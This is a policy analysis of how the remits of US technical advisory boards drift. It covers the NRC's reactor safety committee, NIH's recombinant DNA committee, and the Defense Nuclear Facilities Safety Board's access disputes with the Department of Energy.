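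Membership has changed less than the remit. *737th Meeting, Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (NRC, 2026) lists nine members in July 2026, and the agency had called for new candidates in May (NRC, 2026). The new rule requires at least seven members, while the statute sets only a maximum of 15. According to the NRC, the committee still has its own executive director and a technical support branch.

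The NRC is meanwhile rewriting much of its rulebook. According to a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published in September, the changes include 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents. The letter includes a question to the NRC about the reactor safety committee's role in the rulemakings. One proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Advising on radiation protection was one of the safety committee's four purposes in 2024 but no longer is, so the Commission has more freedom to decide whether the safety committee sees such a proposal.

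### The case for a smaller role

Supporters of the cut argue that the committee duplicates the work of the regulator's staff. When Congress created the committee, the regulator had few experts of its own. *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act*, from Rep. Harshbarger's office, points out that the NRC has since built up a large technical staff, which reviews each application before the committee does. The government also wants hundreds of new reactors. If many of them use the same few designs, the committee could spend much of its time on features it has already reviewed.

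Even people who value the committee accept part of this argument. At a June 2026 hearing, former NRC commissioner Jeffrey Merrifield said it had been "very valuable" when the Commission wanted a second opinion on a hard technical question. But Merrifield, who had taken part in a study that interviewed more than 35 former commissioners and senior staff, also thought the committee could work more efficiently. Maria Korsnick, who heads the industry's trade association, called it "a needed body" that could focus on new issues without losing its curiosity, according to the House Energy Subcommittee's *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform*.

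The committee had started to streamline its reviews before the order. After its long review of NuScale's small reactor, it assessed its own performance and decided to concentrate on the main safety questions that affect multiple parts of a design. Its chairman, Greg Halnon, welcomed the November rule as "reflective of our mission", according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

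The evidence on delay and cost is weaker. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) found that the committee's past reviews took about 3 to 11 percent of the total time for new reactor licensing, or roughly six weeks to five months of a four-year process. That delay matters to a company paying interest on a loan, but other steps take up most of the licensing time. The paper could not estimate the cost to applicants well because the NRC does not publish enough data.

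The NRC estimates that its rule will save $16.1 million in total before discounting, or about $390,000 a year at a 7 percent discount rate. The seven-member minimum adds no measurable savings, since the committee already had only nine members. The savings look small for an agency that regulates the American nuclear industry.

### The case against it

A second review is partly meant to duplicate the first. The NRC's staff spend months with an applicant's documents and can come to share the applicant's assumptions, so a committee that starts fresh has a chance of catching what they missed. In the NuScale review, the committee found that under some conditions the cooling water in part of the reactor could lose too much boron, which operators dissolve in the water to slow the nuclear reaction. NuScale changed the design and some control settings.

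Many reactors now in development use unfamiliar fuels and coolants, backed by little operating experience and few experiments. Bowen and colleagues conclude that the committee's review of such designs improves safety and public confidence. Supporters of the cut do not really dispute this, because they want the committee to review novel designs in particular.

The rule may make problems in familiar reactors harder to find. In some accidents, pumps have to recirculate cooling water from the bottom of the containment building through screens that catch debris. The committee was the first to warn that chemical reactions and mats of loose fibre could clog these screens, and that bigger screens might let more fibre through and cause trouble downstream. The screens were in ordinary pressurised-water reactors already in service, so a reviewer looking only for novel technology might well have passed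 over them. The NRC says emerging safety issues remain within the committee's scope, so the rule might still cover a discovery like this. But someone has to notice a problem before anyone can classify it as emerging, and the committee now has fewer chances to notice one.

It also matters who decides which issues are novel. Bowen and colleagues think Congress should let the committee decline unnecessary reviews and keep its authority to choose which matters to review. This would save much of the time without letting the regulator steer its reviewer away from an awkward subject. The committee could still review too much, which is a reasonable worry given how its work grew. But an unnecessary review takes some weeks, and the committee can correct the mistake next time, while a missed hazard may stay in a plant for decades.

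Political pressure strengthens the case for leaving the choice with the committee. Bowen and colleagues argue that an independent committee can help protect the NRC's decisions while the Trump administration is challenging the agency's independence. Richard Meserve, one of the report's authors, is a former NRC chairman and may be inclined to defend the older arrangement. Still, *Trump v. Slaughter* probably lets the president fire NRC commissioners at will, which may make them reluctant to refer a question to the committee if the answer could delay a reactor he wants.

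Congress could soon cut the safety committee's mandate further than the order did. In July 2026 Representative Diana Harshbarger, a Republican from Tennessee, introduced a bill to end the compulsory review of every reactor application, according to her office's *Harshbarger Introduces Bill to Refocus Nuclear Safety Reviews on Advanced Reactors* (2026). She explained in the House Energy Subcommittee's *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power* that the safety committee would focus on novel, safety-significant reactor design issues that it has not already acted on.

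The bill drew more disagreement than the five other nuclear bills at the subcommittee's July session, according to *House Subcommittee Advances Six Nuclear Bills to Streamline NRC Licensing*, from Rep. Scott Peters's office. The House passed it in November, as Keith (2026) reported in *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*. It needs the Senate's approval before this Congress ends in January. A later Commission could restore renewals, research reviews and the 90-day response by writing another rule. But if the bill becomes law, only Congress could restore the guarantee it created after Fermi-1 that the committee reviews every power reactor application and the public can read its report.

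## Why do mandates drift, and in which directions?

The reactor committee gained duties for decades and then lost most of those that Congress had not written into its statute. Political scientists have studied similar changes in parliaments, pension systems and regulatory agencies. Some ask how rules can change while an institution survives, and others ask why founders lose control of what they set up.

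### Changing a rule without repealing it

In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen start from the observation that nobody can write a rule precise enough for every future case, so the people who apply a rule always have some room to change what it does. They build on earlier work by Jacob Hacker and by Thelen with Wolfgang Streeck.

Layering means adding new rules while the old ones stay in force. A school system might keep its neighbourhood schools and add vouchers that families can spend elsewhere. Each addition can be small, but over the years enough pupils and money may leave to weaken the original schools. Reformers often choose layering because they lack the power to repeal the old rules.

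Conversion means putting an old rule to a new use. Congress passed the Sherman Antitrust Act in 1890 to break up business trusts. But corporations persuaded federal courts that union organising was also "in restraint of trade" (Hacker, Pierson and Thelen, 2015, *Drift and conversion*).

In this literature, drift happens when a rule stays fixed while the world changes around it. "Policy drift" is a clearer name for this, since "mandate drift" uses the word more broadly. For example, Congress sets the US minimum wage in dollars, so inflation lowers its real value until Congress raises it. Anyone who wants a lower minimum wage only has to block that vote. Galvin and Hacker note that policy drift often overlaps with conversion, because officials may reinterpret an ambiguous rule while its surroundings change.

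Reformers can also replace the old rules outright, which Mahoney and Thelen call displacement. They expect the type of change to depend on how easily opponents can block it and how much room the rules leave for interpretation:

| | Rules leave little room | Rules leave a lot of room |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents can easily block change | Layering | Policy drift |
| Opponents can hardly block change | Displacement | Conversion |

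The reactor committee fits this scheme fairly well. Its statute was hard to amend, so Congress and the regulator added duties alongside it. When the NRC wanted a smaller committee, it rewrote its own regulations, a change that few people outside the executive branch could block. But the statute's open-ended clause on other duties also allowed other types of change, so the scheme is more useful for classifying changes afterwards than for predicting them.

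### Departing from the founding bargain

Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast treat a law as a bargain among the politicians who passed it. The agency that carries it out has its own aims and usually knows more about the subject than the politicians do. If the agency moves away from the bargain, correcting it takes a new law, which either house of Congress or the president can block if they prefer the agency's version.

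The founders therefore try to prevent the problem. McNollgast's *The Political Economy of Law* summarises research on how politicians use procedures to steer agencies, courts and later officials. A law can specify whom the agency must consult, what evidence it must consider and when it must announce its plans, so that the groups the founders care about can object in time. The 1957 rule requiring the reactor committee to report publicly on every power reactor application is one such procedure.

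Murray Horn and Kenneth Shepsle pointed out in 1989 that the coalition that founds an agency changes too. A procedure that keeps the agency obedient to politicians will keep it obedient to new ones after an election. Preventing the agency from departing from its founders' aims (bureaucratic drift) can therefore make it easier for later politicians to do so (what Horn and Shepsle call coalitional drift). Giving the agency more independence has the opposite effect. The legal scholar Jonathan Macey argued that founders don't have to trade one danger for the other, because a carefully designed agency can limit both.

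Legislators seem to be aware of the problem. *Delegation and Discretion in Anticipation of Coalitional Drift* (2009) reported strong evidence, based on US trade laws from 1890 to 1990, that expected changes of government affect how much discretion Congress gives an agency. The dismissal of the Homeland Security boards' members in January 2025 is a plain case of coalitional drift. The people with power over the Cyber Safety Review Board had changed, although the board had kept to its remit.

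A board that never goes beyond its original text may also serve its founders badly, because the effects of a fixed text can shift as the world changes. Callander and Krehbiel model this problem for legislators, who can respond by delegating to an agency that can adjust. In their model, politics could in principle cancel out the drift completely but rarely does, because whoever controls the legislative agenda can benefit from some of it.

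### Five causes

These theories and the history of actual boards suggest five causes of mandate drift.

**The legislature adds tasks.** Giving an existing board another duty is easier than founding a new body, because the board already has members, staff and a reputation. Congress did this kind of layering in 1977, when it gave the reactor committee the duty to review reactor safety research.

Regulators refer awkward questions to a board because a decision is easier to defend when outside experts have recommended it. They can also stop referring questions, which shrinks the board's work without changing its remit. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which licenses medicines in the United States, consulted its advisory committees on 55 percent of new drug approvals in 2010 and only 6 percent in 2021. *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook* (Abrams, 2026) takes these figures from a study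 in the journal *Health Affairs*.

**The board opens reviews itself.** Members notice a problem nobody asked them about, as the reactor committee did with generic safety issues. They may be conscientious or simply enjoy the influence, and outsiders can hardly tell which. The body under review may push back, as the US Department of Energy did in 2018 with Order 140.1, which restricted a nuclear safety board's access.

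**An accident widens the field.** Politicians have to respond quickly, and strengthening a board that already exists is one of the quickest responses available.

**The technology changes after the mandate is written.** A mandate that names a specific technique starts to become outdated when researchers invent another. The board can then follow the text literally and cover a shrinking share of the field, or interpret it broadly and invite complaints that it is exceeding its mandate.

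Most of these causes expand a board's work, but that expansion can lead to later cuts. Each new duty is likely to overlap with somebody else's, and overlap is the usual argument for taking duties away. The authority can often remove the added duties by itself, because many of them rest on its own rules.

### The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee

The US Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) went through most of these changes. BioCentury's *RAC reborn as NExTRAC to advise NIH on safety, ethics* (2019) described the committee's history as "decades of waxing and waning authority".

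Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined from different sources. In 1974 biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone some experiments with it, because nobody knew whether the altered organisms could spread disease. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of American biomedical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards, find ways to keep the new molecules from spreading, and write guidelines.

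NIH created the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) that October, according to a timeline by the National Academies. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014) notes that the concerns were political as well as scientific from the start and included misuse of the technology.

In 1975 scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, proposed resuming recombinant DNA research with safeguards that matched the risk of each experiment. NIH published guidelines based on this principle in June 1976. Riskier experiments needed stronger containment, such as sealed laboratories or bacteria too weak to survive outside them. NIH could not issue binding regulations, so it enforced the guidelines as a condition of its funding. It could amend them much faster than a regulation, and did so many times.

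The feared accidents did not happen. By the early 1980s NIH had relaxed the guidelines and left oversight of most laboratory experiments to the universities' own biosafety committees. The RAC could have faded away then, but scientists were beginning to apply the technique to people.

**Human gene transfer** means putting genetic material into a patient, usually to treat a disease. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried it on two patients abroad in 1980 without his university's approval. In the following years the RAC prepared to review such trials and listed the points researchers had to address. These covered safety and also ethics, such as how researchers would choose patients and what they would tell them. The committee also declined to consider changes that patients could pass on to their children. It discussed each trial's plan in public, and the NIH director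 then decided whether to approve the trial. The first authorised gene therapy trial began in 1990.

Researchers now needed approval from both NIH and the FDA. Morgan reported in *Biotech Panel Wrestles With Oversight Role* that new DNA technology had outpaced the RAC's original charter while other agencies were moving to regulate genetic experiments. NIH proposed abolishing the committee in 1996 but kept it after public objections. In 1997 NIH left the approval of individual trials to the FDA. The RAC could still discuss novel protocols in public but no longer had a role in approving them.

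In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died in a gene transfer trial at the University of Pennsylvania. NIH then strengthened the RAC's oversight of trials, as Melinda Young recounts. From October 2000, the RAC had to finish reviewing a novel protocol before researchers could enrol patients. This again gave the committee some control over when a trial could start, three years after it had lost its part in approvals.

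By 2014 gene transfer was much less novel. The FDA regulated the trials, one kind of local committee reviewed patient protection, and another reviewed biological safety. According to the Online Ethics Center's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014), researchers and institutions with NIH funding also had to submit their protocols to NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). The Institute of Medicine advised NIH to keep the RAC's public reviews only for exceptional trials, such as the first use of a new delivery method in people, and only where other bodies could not review them adequately. NIH adopted a selective system in 2016.

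Three years later NIH ended the protocol reviews altogether. NIH (2019) said it wanted to streamline oversight and remove reporting that duplicated existing regulation. It also closed a national database of gene transfer studies. Young argued that local boards would have to take on more responsibility.

### The successor committee

NIH renamed the committee the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC) and changed its subject to emerging biotechnologies, whether or not they involved recombinant DNA. NIH said this brought the committee closer to its original mandate as a "transparent forum" for science, safety and ethics. That description is generous. The RAC did discuss public concerns, but in 1974 Berg and his colleagues had asked for a body that would study specific hazards and write rules to contain them.

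The successor's charter, which appears on NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page, also limits the committee to areas of research on which NIH requests advice. Under the charter, the committee is expected to hold about two full meetings a year and have the equivalent of less than one full-time staff member.

NIH first asked the committee for a framework for choosing topics, and then for advice on gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a population faster than normal inheritance allows, including whether NIH could ever support releasing such organisms outdoors. Later reports covered the use of personal data in research (2023) and ways to involve the public in designing clinical studies (November 2025). In five years the committee moved from engineered organisms to public engagement, entirely at NIH's request.

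In May 2025 NIH Director Jay Bhattacharya emailed the members that the committee was closing. He praised their public engagement work at their last meeting that autumn, according to a news summary from the Center for Genetics and Society. Abrams, who works for the advocacy group Public Citizen, dates the termination to June and says the official reason was cost cutting. The charter puts the annual cost at about $420,000, including staff.

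NIH nevertheless filed a new two-year charter on 24 September 2025, five days before the date the Federal Register (2025) had announced for the final meeting. NIH may have recorded its decision in June, and the new charter may only have allowed the last meeting to go ahead. Under the charter, the committee could exist until September 2027.

Its changing subject matter probably made it easier to close, but the federal government was also closing many other advisory committees. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, ended 75 of its 273 advisory committees in 2025, by Abrams's count. NASA disbanded more than half of its advisory boards, according to Scientific American's *Key U.S. science panels are being axed*.

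### Adaptation or overreach?

The RAC's history includes sensible changes as well as doubtful ones. Four questions help to tell useful adaptation from overreach:

1. Does the work concern the same hazard that the board was founded to examine?
2. Does the board already have the competence for it?
3. Would nobody else perform this duty?
4. Did the authority or the board make the change openly, so that outsiders could object?

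An expansion is a useful adaptation if the answer to all four questions is yes. For a cut, the first three questions apply to the work the board loses. If all three answers are yes, the cut leaves a gap, even if the authority made it openly.

The table applies the test to each change after the committee's founding. NIH set out the committee's duties in public guidelines and charters, so the answer to the fourth question is yes for every change, and the table omits it.

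| Change | Same hazard? | Competence at hand? | Nobody else? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most laboratory work goes to local committees, by the early 1980s | Yes | Yes | No, local committees could do it | Sound cut |
| Human gene transfer, 1980s | Partly | Partly | Yes for public review, no for safety | Probably useful |
| Ethics of gene transfer, 1980s | Doubtful | Partly, after NIH broadened the membership | Yes for public review of each trial | Undecided |
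| End of the approval role, 1997 | Yes | Yes | No, the FDA had to approve trials anyway | Sound cut |
| Stronger review after Gelsinger's death | Yes, if patient safety already belonged to the remit | Yes | Yes for public review | Useful |
| Selective review, advised in 2014 | Yes | Yes | No for routine trials | Sound cut |
| End of protocol review, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes for public review of novel trials | Probably went too far |
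| NExTRAC's wider subject, 2019–2025 | Yes for gene drives, no for public engagement | Mostly | Unclear | Mixed |

Whether the move to human gene transfer counts as drift depends on how the hazard is described. A trial on a consenting patient was within the committee's subject if the hazard was recombinant DNA, but not if it was an altered organism escaping from a laboratory. Berg's group had worried mainly about escape and spread. By that standard, the 2021 gene drive report was closer to the founding purpose than most of the gene therapy reviews.

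Ethical questions are harder still, because they depend partly on values. A molecular biologist has no special authority on the values involved in allowing inherited genetic changes. NIH broadened the board's membership to include people with other backgrounds, but an authority that can appoint new members can make a board look competent for nearly anything. Asking whether a board is competent is therefore a useful check only if someone does it before the new members are appointed.

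When NIH ended the RAC's protocol review in 2019, it was right that the FDA already reviewed the safety of these trials. But the FDA does much of that work confidentially, while the RAC let other researchers and the public hear experts question a risky plan before it went ahead. Whether the cut left a gap or only removed duplication depends on whether that public discussion counts as a separate duty.

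An open process does not by itself show that a change in mandate was justified. NIH developed the 2019 change with the FDA and took public comments for 60 days, but neither step shows whether the reviews were still worth having. The public engagement report was produced just as openly, and it fails the test about the hazard. NIH had assigned the topic, so "overreach" in this case describes how NIH used the committee, not an attempt by the committee to expand its own mandate.

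## What happens when the overseen body disputes the board's reach?

NIH could easily steer its committee because the committee's later charter limited it to subjects NIH chose. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) has much better formal protection, with a statute, its own technical staff and a legal right to information. But the Department of Energy, which the board oversees, has twice told its own employees that this right is narrower than the board believes.

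### An owner that regulates itself

The Department of Energy owns the sites where the United States builds, maintains and dismantles nuclear weapons, and contractors run the sites. During the Cold War the government shielded this work from independent oversight to maximise production, and workers and nearby communities suffered serious harm, according to the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026). Congress founded the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in September 1988 to give the public more assurance that these sites were safe.

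Congress did not set up an outside regulator alongside the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The board's statutory mission, according to its *Our Mission and History*, is to advise the Secretary of Energy "as operator and regulator" of the facilities. Because the Department of Energy fills both roles, the board has no separate regulator to turn to when the department withholds a document.

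The statute sets these terms:

- The president nominates five members, and the Senate confirms them. They serve for five years.
- Members must be "respected experts in the field of nuclear safety", and no more than three may belong to the same party, according to DNFSB.
- They may not work for the department or its contractors, or have a significant financial relationship with either.
- The Secretary must cooperate fully and give the board access to the facilities, people and information it "considers necessary" for its work.

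The board therefore passes all four tests of an independent technical advisory board. It can review designs, investigate events and recommend changes, but it cannot set safety requirements or punish anyone for breaking them. Its one binding power, unusual for an adviser, is to order the Secretary to report to it on a subject by a certain date.

The board oversaw more than 150 facilities at ten sites in 2020, according to *DOE and the Safety Board Should Collaborate to Develop a Written Agreement* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The board had about 90 staff in 2019, most of them in its technical office. Ten were resident inspectors, who work permanently at five of the sites, watch daily operations and send the board weekly reports. Through them, the board can get information without making a formal request.

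The 1988 statute excludes "the safety of atomic weapons" from the board's remit, but in 1991 Congress added the assembly, disassembly and testing of weapons to it. Most of this work takes place at the Pantex Plant in Texas. The board does not judge a weapon's design, but it examines whether something at the plant, such as a faulty electrical tester, could endanger people working on a weapon. The statute gives it access to any weapons information it needs for that purpose. This boundary is hard to draw in practice, and the department has disputed it again in 2026.

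### How a recommendation moves

A formal recommendation has to go through several steps:

1. The board sends the Secretary a draft with its supporting analysis. The Secretary has 30 days to comment, and the board can allow more time.
2. The board sends the final version and publishes it in the Federal Register. The public then has 30 days to comment.
3. Within 45 days of publication, the Secretary must accept or reject the recommendation, in whole or in part, and publish the response. The board can grant up to 45 more days.
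4. If the Secretary rejects any part, the board can reaffirm or revise the recommendation. The Secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons and report them to Congress.
5. For whatever the Secretary accepts, the department owes the board an implementation plan within 90 days of the final decision, or 135 if it needs an extension.
6. The department has a year to carry out the plan. If it needs longer, the Secretary must explain the delay to Congress.

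If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health and safety, it skips the draft and the comment periods. It sends the recommendation to the president as well as the Secretary, and the president decides after hearing the Secretary's view.

This duty to respond is much stronger than any owed to the reactor committee, because the Secretary of Energy would need an act of Congress to remove it.

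The Secretary rejected Recommendation 2019-2, which concerned the facilities at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina that handle tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen used in nuclear weapons. The board had worried that a serious accident, such as a fire after an earthquake, could expose nearby workers to large doses of radiation. In October 2023, the board used its binding power to require a yearly report and briefing on improvements to the facilities' safety systems. The department missed the deadline of 4 April 2026 without explanation, according to a letter to the Secretary from DNFSB (2026).

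An accepted recommendation can also stall. The department accepted enough of Recommendation 2020-1, on its nuclear safety requirements, to owe the board an implementation plan, but parts of that plan were still overdue in July 2026. DNFSB (2026) told Congress that month that the department had so far responded to three reporting requirements but had met none of the implementation commitments due or outstanding in the first half of the year. A count of accepted recommendations would therefore overstate the board's influence. The statute requires the Secretary to take a public position, but it relies on Congress to act if the work is not done.

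### Order 140.1

For two decades a departmental manual governed the department's day-to-day dealings with the board. The department and the board wrote the first version together in 1996. In May 2018 the department replaced the manual with Order 140.1, which it wrote without the board. The head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department responsible for weapons, sent the board's chairman a draft less than three weeks before the order came out.

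Some of the department's complaints were reasonable. Its staff had been trying to update the manual since 2006. One passage in it let the board accept or reject the department's implementation plans, although the statute gives the board no such authority. The department's own manual had therefore let the board's mandate drift towards approval power. In April 2017 the directors of the national laboratories complained that the board had become the "de facto regulator" of all the department's work, including work unrelated to defence. The Deputy Secretary later told a hearing that the manual had blurred the difference between the department, which owns and regulates the sites, and its outside advisers.

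But the order went well beyond correcting the manual. It defined public health and safety as covering only people outside a site's boundaries, which excluded the workers inside. It also exempted facilities in the department's lower hazard categories, on the ground that an accident there could harm only people on the site. Defense Daily reported that the order sharply limited the board's access to contractors, who do most of the work at the sites.

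The board objected that the order "wrongly attempts to diminish" its ability to do its statutory job. In December 2018 the Secretary replied that the order did not hinder cooperation and was consistent with the law. By then NNSA had shut the board's staff out of some Pantex meetings in which experts deliberate on whether work on nuclear explosives is safe. Reports by both agencies mention the board's staff attending such meetings from 1993 to 2018.

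GAO compared the order with the statute as it stood in 2018 and largely sided with the board. The statute let the board decide what access it needed, but the order left out the words "as the Board considers necessary", which gave that decision to the department. The order also let the department withhold drafts and other internal deliberations, a restriction that was not in the statute.

The law was less clear about workers, because the statute did not define "public". The department drafted a legal opinion that the word excluded workers. But in its annual reports from 1992 to 2015, the department had routinely discussed the board's role in worker safety, and since 1990 it had accepted at least seven recommendations on the subject without disputing the board's authority. GAO noted that an agency may change its policy if it explains why, and found that the department had not given an explanation.

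The board issued its tritium recommendation while the order was in force. Much of it would have fallen outside the board's remit under the order's definition, because it was largely about workers on the site.

### A law and a written agreement

Congress settled most of these questions in December 2019 by amending the board's statute. It added employees and contractors to the board's mission and changed "ready access" to "prompt and unfettered access". It also barred the board from publishing deliberative information that the law protects, which implies that the board is entitled to see it. The department replaced the order with Order 140.1A in June 2020.

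That October, GAO warned that the dispute could recur because the department had again revised its order without addressing the board's remaining concerns. In particular, the two agencies disagreed on how to interpret a clause that lets the Secretary deny access to information. GAO recommended a written agreement, which both agencies accepted, and better training for site staff, which the department declined to provide.

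In 2021, Congress directed the agencies to write the agreement, and they signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022. *DOE, DNFSB nail down details of board oversight* (Barber, 2022) reports that a 19-page supplement followed that June, covering everyday matters such as access to the sites' databases. The board reported no denials in the first half of 2025 (DNFSB, 2025).

### The dispute returns

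From October 2025, the board's staff found that a growing number of their requests to NNSA sites went unanswered. On 10 March 2026, two senior officials, James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the department's cleanup office, sent new instructions to the managers of its field offices. Managers who thought a request might fall outside the board's authority were to provide nothing and refer it to headquarters. They were never to share draft safety standards. Where existing orders differed, the memorandum "should control" until the department rewrote those orders, so the two officials had overridden parts of an order that the department had issued to comply with an act of Congress.

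The table compares the positions on four points.

| Question | Statute in 2018 | Order 140.1 | Statute since December 2019 | Memorandum of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the board needs to see? | The board | The department | The board | Headquarters, if a field office doubts the board's authority |
| Does the remit include workers? | Not stated, but both agencies had long acted as if it did | No | Yes | Yes |
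| Can the department withhold drafts? | No such exception | Yes | No, but the board must keep protected material confidential | Yes |
| Are any defence nuclear facilities exempt because of a low hazard rating? | No | Yes | No | No |

The department has given up its 2018 position on workers, so the amendment has had a lasting effect. The dispute is now about access to information, including how to read the clause GAO had singled out. McConnell and Sosson cited the clause to argue that the department may sometimes find it appropriate to deny a request. The board replied that the clause lets the Secretary refuse access only to a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the information for their duties.

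In the first half of 2026 the department explicitly denied eight requests, and the board called its access problems the most significant in its history. NNSA stopped letting the board's staff listen to a regular call on safety and operations. It withdrew a weekly report from its Y-12 site in Tennessee because the report contained "deliberative" material. It also withheld the technical reviews behind two permanent exemptions from basic nuclear safety rules at Pantex, saying they were for internal use. Without those reviews the board cannot easily tell whether the exemptions are sound.

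The department also stopped cooperating with a review of the electrical testers that workers use on nuclear explosives at Pantex. A stray current from a tester could cause a serious accident. NNSA met twice with the board's staff, then paused in March to consider whether the board had jurisdiction over the subject. It had still not answered by July.

Several other denials concern the Nevada National Security Site, where scientists test nuclear material with high explosives in an underground laboratory without setting off a self-sustaining chain reaction. The site had no resident inspector in 2020, so the board's staff may depend more on reports, databases and video meetings to oversee it. NNSA withdrew access to several of these in early 2026 without telling the staff, and later restored some reports with parts blacked out. In November, Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety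 watchdog can't get full access* that the board had complained to Congress about the missing reports, schedules and databases.

The board had already warned the department in 2024 that nobody had assessed whether the geological faults running through the laboratory could move in an earthquake. Such movement might make equipment fall on an experiment and set off its explosives. The department replied that NNSA was planning to investigate, but the board said in 2026 that no substantive action had followed, according to Nuclear Power Daily.

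### Who decides where the remit ends?

Part of the department's case is sound. The board is an adviser, and its staff have no right to direct work at a site. The statute does not cover the buildings on a weapons site that have nothing to do with nuclear defence. The board is also entitled only to the information it needs for its responsibilities. If it could bring any subject within its remit by calling a document necessary, the limits in its statute would have very little effect.

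But the department is a poor judge of those limits because it is the body under review. A field manager who dislikes a question can now delay the answer by expressing doubt about jurisdiction, even if headquarters later decides the question was proper. In the case of the testers, NNSA never formally refused to take part in the review, but delay still kept the board from carrying it out.

Advice on a standard is most useful before the department adopts it, but officials may speak more frankly about a draft if outsiders cannot read it, and the memorandum limits the board to standards "currently applicable". In July 2026 the board told Congress that the department was withholding large numbers of draft safety directives and regulations. One document it had asked for was a memorandum on dropping the "as low as reasonably achievable" principle for radiation from all the department's rules. On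 13 August the department announced Project Velocity, an initiative that revised 46 operating directives and cancelled four others. In November a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) asked the department's inspector general to investigate whether contractors had influenced the directive changes and whether the changes weakened federal oversight.

In 2019 Congress sided with the board on the question of drafts, but it did not appoint anyone to settle individual disputes. The board's main remedy is to list the denials in a report to Congress every six months, which works only if Congress acts. After Order 140.1, Congress took 19 months to amend the law. In that time the board held public hearings with senior officials and its chairman testified before a House subcommittee, but the board now has far fewer people to press its case.

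### A board with one member

The board shares responsibility for its weakness with the department. In June 2017 its chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed that the White House abolish or shrink the board, in line with President Trump's plans for a smaller government. The proposal was not adopted, and Sullivan resigned early the next year. Relations among the members were also bad for years. Earlier assessments blamed these poor relations for much of the decline in the board's effectiveness, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), although the board has since fixed most of the problems.

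Vacancies have done more damage. The board has not had all five members since before the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). It needs three members for a quorum and announced in October 2023 that it no longer had one. President Biden announced William White as a nominee in May 2024, but White did not join the board. Joyce Connery retired in January 2025, leaving two members. Thomas Summers finished his second term that October, leaving only Patricia Lee, as Nuclear News reported in *DNFSB's Summers ends board tenure, extending agency's loss of quorum* (2025).

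The 2019 law that strengthened the board's access contributed to this by also stopping members, in most cases, from staying on after their terms until a successor arrives. The rule gives a president who wants a working board a reason to nominate people on time. But if a president does not care, or would rather have no board, the seats empty as terms end, and nobody has to dismiss a member and defend the decision, as Huffman did with the Homeland Security boards.

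After a year without a quorum, the board can offer the department essentially "only nonbinding advice", GAO warned in a passage quoted by The Spokesman-Review in October 2025. The board loses the ability to issue formal recommendations, which start the deadlines and require a public answer, though the Secretary never had to adopt its advice.

Before he left, Summers delegated some powers to senior staff, including the power to require reports from the department, according to Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor. Some of the department's career officials have since argued that it need not answer certain requests while the board lacks a quorum. Lee rejected this in her April letter, saying that the Secretary's duty to cooperate does not depend on how many members the board has. That is a natural reading of the statute, but the Secretary had not replied by July. Either way, the department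 can benefit from the vacancies, because an administration that leaves seats empty gives its own officials a reason to ignore the board.

The staff still do useful work. On 28 October 2026, radioactive material caught fire inside a sealed safety box at a laboratory on the Savannah River Site and burned for 45 minutes. The board's one-page report disclosed that the extinguisher had failed and that workers were handling far more radioactive material than before. Some of the emergency crew were also delayed because their security badges lacked the right designations, according to La Nación's *Fire suppression system failed at a South Carolina lab*. NNSA said the fire had posed no risk to the public and that it was reviewing its emergency plans.

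Such a report can inform the public, but unlike a formal recommendation, it does not oblige the Secretary to respond. To issue recommendations again, the board needs at least two more members, whom the president must nominate and the Senate confirm. Lee's term ends in October 2027. If nobody has joined her by then, the board will probably have no members, although Congress has never voted to abolish it.

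## How can a board depend on regulators and companies and still be independent of them?

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board passes all four tests of an independent technical advisory board, yet it needs the president to fill its seats and the Department of Energy to provide documents. Every board needs somebody to appoint its members, pay for their work, supply information and decide what it discusses, and most members also have careers outside the board. Both the authority and the operator can use these dependencies to influence the advice.

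| Channel | How the authority can use it | How the operator can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | Choose sympathetic members, or leave seats empty | Lobby for its own candidates |
| Money | Cut the budget | Pay the reviewers, or stop paying them |
| Information | Withhold drafts and staff analysis | Withhold records, or send summaries |
| Agenda | Ask narrow questions and pick the speakers | Choose what to submit, and when |
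| Careers | Offer grants and public posts | Offer jobs, consultancies and future access |

Closing one channel can open another. Public funding frees a board from the operator, for instance, but gives the government control of its budget.

### Appointments: the Clean Air committee

Congress established the US Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee in 1977 to advise the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) on national limits for common air pollutants, such as ozone and fine particles. By law, its seven members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. If EPA proposes a limit that differs in an important way from the committee's advice, it has to explain why. This gives an administration that expects unwelcome advice a reason to change the advisers.

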